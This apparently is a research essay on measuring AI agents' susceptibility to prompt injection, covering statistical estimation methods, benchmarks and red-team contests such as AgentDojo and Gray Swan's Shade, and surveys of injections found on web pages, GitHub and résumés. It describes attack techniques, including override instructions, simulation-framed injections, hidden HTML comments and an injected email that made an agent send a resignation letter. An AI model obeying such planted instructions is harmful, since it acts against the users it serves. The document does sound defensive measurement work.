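D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the old outcome probabilities are from the new ones. If the update raised susceptibility from 1% to 2%, D is 0.0031 and the 80 old encounters should count as 53. If it raised susceptibility from 1% to 10%, they should count as six. Even a million old encounters would then count as only seven, because E cannot exceed 1/(2D). Reznik also shows that giving full weight to a large old record that doesn't fit the new system is far worse than ignoring the record.

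The operator doesn't know D, since it depends on the susceptibility of the new version. Reznik finds that a guess within an order of magnitude is good enough, because predictions get only slightly worse when the weight is somewhat off. But the formula is meant to give the best predictions on average, so an operator who fears a bad update should use a lower weight.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes the more cautious approach of conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then substitute for about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further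 winter driving adds less and less confidence, up to a limit set by the assessor's stated beliefs.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. An agent's operator would need a reason to be 90% confident that an updated version is no worse than the old one. Better scores on injection tests are one such reason, but an update may also add tools, which give an attacker more targets. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends asking experts to estimate the effect of the change itself, and warns that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the evidence from the old data.

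Operators can also limit the damage while they wait for evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a self-driving car starts with a restricted deployment and each period of safe operation justifies a wider one. A new version of an agent could similarly start without access to passwords or payments.

The failure probability can change even when the model isn't updated, because the attacks change too. If 60 of the 80 encounters were crude early attempts and later attackers are more skilled, the early ones should get less weight, for the same reason that records from an old model should.

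### Attacks of a kind not yet seen

Records also become less relevant when new kinds of attack appear. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s estimates how often that will happen. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack is of an unseen type is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of attacks seen)

Suppose one template appeared 49 times in the 80 encounters, others appeared 15, 7, 3 and 2 times, and four appeared once each. The estimate is 4/80, or 5%.

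This works because each attack in the record can be treated as if it came after the other 79. Four of the 80 attacks are the only ones of their type, so 5% would have been of a new type to someone who had seen all the others. The next attack should be of a new type about as often.

An extension by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new types a further sample will contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the formula, in which Φₖ is the number of types seen exactly k times and t is the size of the new sample relative to the old one:

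tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For the next 40 attacks, t is 0.5 and the formula predicts about two new types. The formula works well when the new sample is no larger than the original, but can become unstable when it is larger.

An operator can use these figures to judge how much of the coming traffic the record covers directly. The clean record is only indirect evidence about the other 5%, and it helps only if the new attack types are about as hard to resist as the old ones.

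The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If every change of wording makes a new type, almost every attack is new and the estimate approaches 100%. If a type is a broad technique, such as impersonating the user, the estimate may be close to zero. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the ratio of the estimate to the true value may not approach 1, even with unlimited data, unless the probabilities of rare types follow a regular pattern.

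But the main problem is that the method treats attacks as random draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) includes in the usual form of the problem. This is reasonable for butterflies, because catching known species doesn't cause new ones to appear. An attacker who learns that an agent resists all nine known templates has a strong reason to write a tenth. The probability that this attacker's next attack is new is close to 100%, while the estimate from the record is still 5%.

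Software testers face a milder version of this problem. Fuzzers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, and many use earlier results to choose the next input. *STADS* (2018) applies species estimates to fuzzing and finds that this adaptation biases the estimates, mostly at the start of a campaign. The bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that testers can measure the bias during a campaign by comparing each prediction with what happens next.

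Operators could do the same with attacks. If they estimate that 5% of next month's attacks will be new and 30% turn out to be, attackers are probably changing their methods. This check only detects a change after it happens, and attackers can change again at any time. There is also no reason to expect the bias to fade as it does in fuzzing, because attackers can invent new attacks whenever the old ones stop working.

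### Forecasting the worst attack in a large sample

An average susceptibility can also hide a few very effective attacks, like the email about restructuring materials, and an operator can hardly identify them from one outcome per attack. Running the same attack many times lets the operator estimate its success probability, and these probabilities contain information about attacks outside the sample.

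Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to use this information. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. For an injection, this would be the chance that the agent obeys that particular text. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small sample.
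2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches the Gumbel distribution, for which this relationship is approximately linear.

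In practice, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample becomes ten times larger. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds with probability 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it does so twice more, the probability is 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries can therefore indicate the risk of a query that works about one time in sixty, even though the test itself would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

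Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the sample, not only the riskiest.

| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal |
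|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold that no sampled query reached | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the other 28% missed by more than that. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

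In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, as a shortcut for measuring how often a model gave useful instructions in any form. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

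Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth as much. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

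Angell and colleagues also found that a single attempt can miss much of the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They then used the estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The method requires access to the model's weights. They tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so an agent that takes many steps would be a harder case.

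Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no initial examples of the event. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The events were simple, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and their probabilities were known. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

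Yang and colleagues keep the input fixed and study randomness in the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw random inputs and estimate how often a particular rare token is a tiny model's top prediction for the next token. This is closer to the question of how an agent responds to varied attacks. Methods that search for inputs with that effect gave the best estimates. Because such a search can fail to find any, Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding an example.

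Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Their method usually beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were equally serious. When underestimates were much more serious, an older method by Wu and Hilton did better because it tends to overestimate. An operator who worries more about a stolen password than a false alarm should probably accept that bias.

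### Opponents who choose their attacks

These forecasts have the same weakness as the Good–Turing estimate. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their later queries from the same source, and they note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. Their forecast describes the riskiest attack likely to turn up by chance among 100,000, but an attacker can search for such an attack deliberately.

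Suppose one attack in 100,000 works half the time and the rest never work. Susceptibility to randomly chosen attacks is then 0.0005%, and 80 encounters will almost certainly include no successful attack. If an attacker finds the one that works and sends nothing else, susceptibility rises to 50%, although the agent hasn't changed. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a reason to study failures too rare to appear in training.

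An agent that has resisted every attack in 80 encounters, or in 80,000, could still fail every time against an attack that someone designs next week after studying it. The old bound still applies to old attacks, provided the model is the same. But if a tenth of next month's attacks come from opponents who adapt, and the operator knows nothing about how well those will work, the bound on overall susceptibility rises from 3.7% to 13%. Nearly all of the increase comes from attacks that the record doesn't cover, so only tests against people or programs that adapt their attacks can reduce it.

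## What benchmarks and red-team contests measure

A prompt injection test has four parts: a task for the agent, a place where the agent will read planted text, a goal for the attacker, and a judge that decides whether the agent carried out that goal. The first three make up a scenario, and one try at a scenario is an attempt. The measured failure rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against its model Claude Opus 5, while another succeeded in 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios.

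### How a test is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use tools in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that the agent has to read for its task. In one of the bank tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One of the attacker's goals in the bank is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. When the agent has finished, a short program checks the accounts to see whether the money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because it might have to read the injection too, and a good injection could hijack it.

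AgentDojo originally had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal from the same environment gave 629 cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. In the main experiment, all 629 injections used the same template, an "important message" telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, so they provide much less evidence than 629 independent attacks would.

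The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's whole goal. One goal in AgentDojo's travel environment was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o, the model Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely, often did one but never both, and the benchmark counts doing only one as a failed attack. A weak agent can also score well because it can't do what the attacker wants, so AgentDojo separately tests whether the agent can achieve each attacker's goal when the user asks for it directly.

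Small details of the attack had large effects on its success rate. An injection that named neither the model nor the user succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Naming both correctly raised the rate only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and gives every model the same test, but a defence can pass by stopping only those attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. It worked reasonably well against their attack template, but they expected it to fail against an attacker who adds an instruction to ignore any later instructions.

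Another defence, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Clever wording helps less against this defence, but an attacker can target a user whose task requires all the tools the attack needs. This was true in 17% of the cases. An agent that has to pay a bill, for example, needs a tool that can send money.

Even crude adaptation helps the attacker. Using the best of four wordings for each case raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo by another 10%. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

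OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the target agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection, and repeats this process several times before choosing a final version. One of the resulting emails made an agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

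Both attackers Anthropic used on Opus 5 are versions of Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. A low score against this version mainly shows that attacks developed on earlier models no longer work. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts per scenario.

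| Model (detectors for injections switched off) | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the stronger one, so testing with a weak attacker can rank models in the wrong order. Anthropic's detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

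Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test rather than a realistic threat, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. That objection is fair for most private deployments but weaker for an agent that works on a public software project, where an attacker may be able to copy the setup and practice attacks on it.

### The public contest of 2026

Human attackers adapt too. In a three-week contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models from nine developers. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, but could write only in one fixed place, such as the body of an email.

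Contestants could try an attack, look at the response and submit it for judging only if they liked the result. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least; both have since been superseded. In between, attacks succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

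| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate in a rerun of 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The scenario counts exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

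Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, since real attackers know less about their targets. They are right that real attackers know less, but the bound doesn't account for differences in skill. The average includes many poor attempts, and a few skilled contestants produced a disproportionate share of the results. In the rerun, which left out attacks that had never worked, the success rate against Claude was five times as high. A capable attacker who knows less than the contestants did could still succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

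In one example of related attacks from the contest, a contestant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

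### From attempts to scenarios

An attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance than the rate per attempt suggests. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But a 1% average can also arise in ways that give very different results.

| What lies behind a 1% rate per attempt | Scenarios broken after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
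|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% success rate | 9.6% | 63% |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% rate, the rest 0% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One scenario in 100 always fails, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

The more the successes concentrate in a few scenarios, the less an attacker gains on average from repetition. Published results show this concentration. In the table, the Opus 4.5 figures are Gray Swan's, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, and the Opus 4.6 figures are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat. The other two rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to the rate per attempt.

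| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

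The last row is the most extreme. Opus 5 failed in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in 2,600 attempts across the other 13. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about nine of them. Anyone deploying the agent would want to know why that one scenario was vulnerable, but the 0.54% average doesn't show that the failures were concentrated there.

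Learning can have the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may do better on the next attempt. In the contest, successes against several models began to climb faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempt. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had by then found methods that worked and were reusing them. Repeated attempts on a real system also make it more likely that somebody will notice them, and no formula based on p and k accounts for that.

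Rates per scenario depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, and they move in large steps when there are few scenarios. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, safeguards cut the attack success rate on a graphical interface from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. The eighth counted as broken because one attempt in 200 succeeded.

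The labels can also confuse readers. In the May card, Anthropic reported one coding result as 7.03% for "1 attempt" and 57.5% for "200 attempts". In the July card, it reported the same result as 7.03% of attempts and 23 of 40 scenarios, so the earlier 57.5% was a share of scenarios.

### One developer's browser tests

Anthropic's published results for browser agents show how hard it is to track progress when the tests change. Each single-attempt rate in the table below either excludes attacks the agent never saw or comes from scenarios chosen so that the agent would see the attack.

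| Model | Published | Scenarios and attempts | Model alone: attempts | Model alone: scenarios | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | not given | 1.4% | not given |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
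| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |

The 2026 rows are for models that reason before they act, a setting that Anthropic calls thinking.

In the November 2025 test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. The company's older safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. The attacker made 100 attempts per scenario, so it could have succeeded at least once in as few as 1.4% of scenarios, if every attempt in those scenarios worked, or in all of them, if the successes were spread evenly.

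The jump to 31.5% came from a more thorough search for attacks and does not mean that Opus 4.8 was a worse model. Attacks in the earlier automated test had almost stopped working on Opus 4.8, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to find new ones in more complex web pages. The red-teamers developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. Within a few months, the same kind of agent had gone from near-perfect scores to failing at least once in most scenarios.

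Part of the later improvement came from the safeguards. In the July card, Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 with "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions as well as using detectors to inspect what it reads. Opus 4.8 failed in 0.08% of attempts, compared with 0.5% under the safeguards of the May test. Fable 5.1 did not improve on Opus 5 in the September test. Without safeguards, it failed in 2.64% of attempts across the 110 scenarios, slightly more than Opus 5's 2.09%.

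Some of the failures attributed to Fable 5.1 came from an older model, which answers in its place when a filter for hacking or biology content blocks a request. Sessions with this substitution made up 16% of the attempts and 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Including them is a reasonable way to test the product, since customers get the same substitution, but it makes the overall failure rate a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself. The low failure rate in the remaining sessions isn't a safe measure of the model either, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks.

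Press coverage can omit these distinctions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with the 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios, which is the result with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of those scenarios. Even with auto mode on, the true rate could be above zero. By the rule of three, 1,290 independent attempts without a successful attack would put the upper bound at 0.23%, but counting the 129 scenarios as the independent units raises it to 2.3%. Neither bound covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

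Newer models have already replaced most of those in the table. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic announced two more models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Comparing developers

Tests by different developers are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra failed about once in 480 injections from the company's own automated attacker. Fable 5.1 failed about once in 1,000 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the figures don't show which model is more resistant.

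Gray Swan's benchmark tests models from several developers against the same attacks, which are taken from the company's contests and worked on several models. In the July version, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5. In the September version, the rate was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest for any non-Anthropic model. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

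These comparisons come from Anthropic's system cards, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without their protections against injection, but tested the other developers' models through public services, which may include safeguards. This difference makes the gap more impressive. The absolute numbers are less stable. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began allowing substitutions by older models.

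A model also does worse on attacks that contestants developed against it. Anthropic therefore flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as not comparable in July, and by September it had dropped every model that contestants had targeted from the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining models face only attacks designed for other models.

### What the tests hold fixed

All of these tests either ensure that the agent encounters an attack or count only the cases where it does. They estimate how susceptible the agent is to a chosen set of attacks. Estimating its failure rate in real use also requires knowing which attacks agents encounter there and how often.

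Several fixed conditions make the tests harsher than ordinary use. Contestants could see the conversation they were breaking into, while an attacker who hides text on a public web page usually doesn't know who will read it, with which model or for what task. In AgentDojo, guessing a name wrong halved the success rate. Shade could try 200 times with no risk of being blocked. Many of the tests also switch off safeguards that customers would have.

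Other conditions make these tests easier for the agent. Dziemian and colleagues allowed one planted text and one turn, so attackers could not build up an attack over several messages. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an agent that keeps its memory between tasks could follow a planted instruction to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tools the attack needs. A test that clears the memory after each task cannot detect such a delayed attack.

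The judge also checks for one particular harmful action. If the injection asks for a bank transfer and the agent instead reveals the account balance, the judge may count the attack as failed, even though the balance might be useful to a real attacker.

Tests are also meant to fix the agent's settings, such as whether thinking is on. Gray Swan found that its tests of Anthropic's newest models "without thinking" had run with thinking on. For Opus 5 on a graphical interface, the July system card reported that 0.39% of attempts without thinking ended in failure, and the corrected figure in September was 3.57%. Operators choose such settings for cost and speed, and their agents can be several times as vulnerable as the one in the headline result.

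Finally, test scenarios only imitate real work. In the contest, 4.82% of attack attempts on tool-calling agents succeeded, compared with 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. They suspect that the realistic scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, agents may resist attacks better in real work than in artificial tests. But the coding scenarios also had different tasks and attacks, and the contest results are not enough to tell which difference explains the lower rate.

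## How often hostile instructions appear in what agents read

Benchmarks present the agent with an attack, so they can't measure how often an agent encounters one in ordinary work. In 2026, several research teams published the results of searches for injections in material that agents read. The headline rates range from one in 3.3 million items on GitHub to one in a hundred résumés. Some of that variation reflects real differences between the sources, but much of it comes from different decisions about what to count.

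### Web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They took some phrases from earlier research and incident reports and generated others by swapping in different verbs and nouns. The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers grouped matches that had the same wording and position, judged many of them a group at a time, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or 8.1 affected pages per million searched.

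Other writers often quote a higher figure. Nakibly and Babo, for example, give the rate on the open web as roughly 13 per million pages. That figure counts injections rather than pages, and because some pages contain several, this raises the rate to 10.1 per million. It also includes 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Khodayari and colleagues found these by searching for the same phrases, so nobody knows how many pages without injections to include in the total, and they estimate prevalence from the Common Crawl results alone.

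A small number of site owners produced most of this text. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts, out of 24.8 million in the search. Across all three sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one is an instruction to return random numbers. Of the 363 templates, 144 appeared only once, which gives a Good–Turing estimate that about 1% of further injections would use a new template. This estimate applies only to injections the phrase search can find.

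Most of the injections seem to come from site owners who want to keep automated readers away. Khodayari and colleagues classified 8,894 as attempts to disrupt the model's work, nearly all by making it produce junk. They found 4,093 meant to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 meant to expose a visitor as a machine, and 1,521 meant to promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or the model's own instructions. One injection can fall into several of these categories.

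Google reported a similar mix in April 2026, after scanning several monthly editions of Common Crawl with 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for known phrases to find candidate pages, used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the surrounding document, and had people review the results. Besides pranks and attempts to promote businesses, Google found one site that tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the user's files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

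The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the rise is hard to interpret because Google gave no absolute counts. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while an increase from 2,500 to 3,300 could not, unless a few sites had added the same text to hundreds of pages. The count also depends on the size of the archive. If one edition had 2 billion pages and the next had 3 billion, there would be 50% more cases even if the rate stayed the same, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for this in its post.

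### GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text instead of particular phrases, specifically HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, like the one in the gemini-cli bug report. Their study covers 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to code) and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. Two thirds come from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest come from a public archive that captures only part of GitHub's activity.

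| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All items in the search | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, without routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast model considered possible injections | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items with hidden text from outside the project's templates | 5,251 |
| Items with hidden text that reviewers judged to address an AI | 2,281 |
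| Attacks | 43 |

The check for templates removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into every new issue or pull request, so one sentence in a template can look like hundreds of injections by different people.

The 2,281 hidden texts amount to 16 per million items, but few are hostile. In 1,519 cases, a project is communicating with its own agents. For example, one project's agents leave hidden notes to claim a task so that other agents skip it. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, often by asking an AI reviewer to use a particular language. A further 345 restrict or identify agents, for example by telling them not to fill in a section meant for a person. The remaining 43 are attacks, which is one per 3.3 million items.

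The total is also misleading about the trend in attacks. In June 2026, 7.0 of every million newly opened items contained hidden text addressed to AI. By September the rate had risen to 15.4 per million, mainly because more projects were using hidden text to coordinate their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. One account posted 11 of the June attacks on a single day.

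### Résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Its main detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés (1.03%) from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The detector first looks for text that is hard to see because it is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. A language model then classifies each hidden passage as either an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of formatting.

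In more than 90% of the résumés with hidden text, the text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and contained no instructions. Explicit instructions, such as a command to recommend the candidate, made up 9.5% of the cases in one dataset and 4.3% in the other. That is about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined.

Job applicants were hiding keywords in their résumés before recruiters used language models, probably to fool ordinary keyword searches. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés through the end of 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either.

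A hidden list of skills can mislead a screening agent, so the employer has good reason to count it. But it doesn't test whether the agent follows an attacker's instructions, and even an agent with perfect resistance to prompt injection could be misled by the list. The relevant rate for estimating susceptibility is therefore one in 1,400.

### How the definition changes the rate

The table shows how much each rate depends on what the researchers count.

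| Material | What counts | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Injections from all three sources, divided by Common Crawl addresses | 12.8 |
| Web | Injections in Common Crawl | 10.1 |
| Web | Pages in Common Crawl with an injection | 8.1 |
| GitHub | Hidden texts addressed to an AI | 16.0 |
| GitHub | Attacks | 0.30 |
| GitHub | Attacks, with each batch of related ones counted once | 0.20 |
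| Résumés | Hidden text of any kind meant to influence screening | 10,300 |
| Résumés | Hidden instructions | about 700 |

Nakibly and Babo define hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. Under this definition, an instruction to skip a check is an attack if a stranger writes it, but configuration if a project writes it for its own agent.

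Even with this rule, they had to make judgements, which can noticeably change a count as small as 43. They left out 11 declared tests that could do no harm and 30 texts aimed at automation that doesn't use AI. But they included six attacks that send data to services popular with security researchers, because those services can receive real secrets. They also counted all 11 issues from the June account, which told any agent working on them to promote the account's projects first.

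A stricter definition of an attack can change which place has the higher rate. Affected pages are 27 times as common on the web as attacks are on GitHub. But 19 of the 43 GitHub attacks try to steal secrets, a rate of 0.13 per million items, while the web study found 13 attempts at data theft. Even if all 13 came from Common Crawl, the web's rate would be 0.011 per million, about a twelfth of GitHub's. The real gap may be smaller, because the search methods differ and a phrase search probably misses carefully written attempts.

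The same problem affects HTTP headers. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header that matched one of their phrases, because such a phrase is unlikely to appear there by accident. A match is good evidence that someone wrote the phrase deliberately, but not that they meant harm. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million responses in Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents. Only 30 of them contained injection attempts. The same company also checked llms.txt, a file where sites leave guidance for language models, and found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

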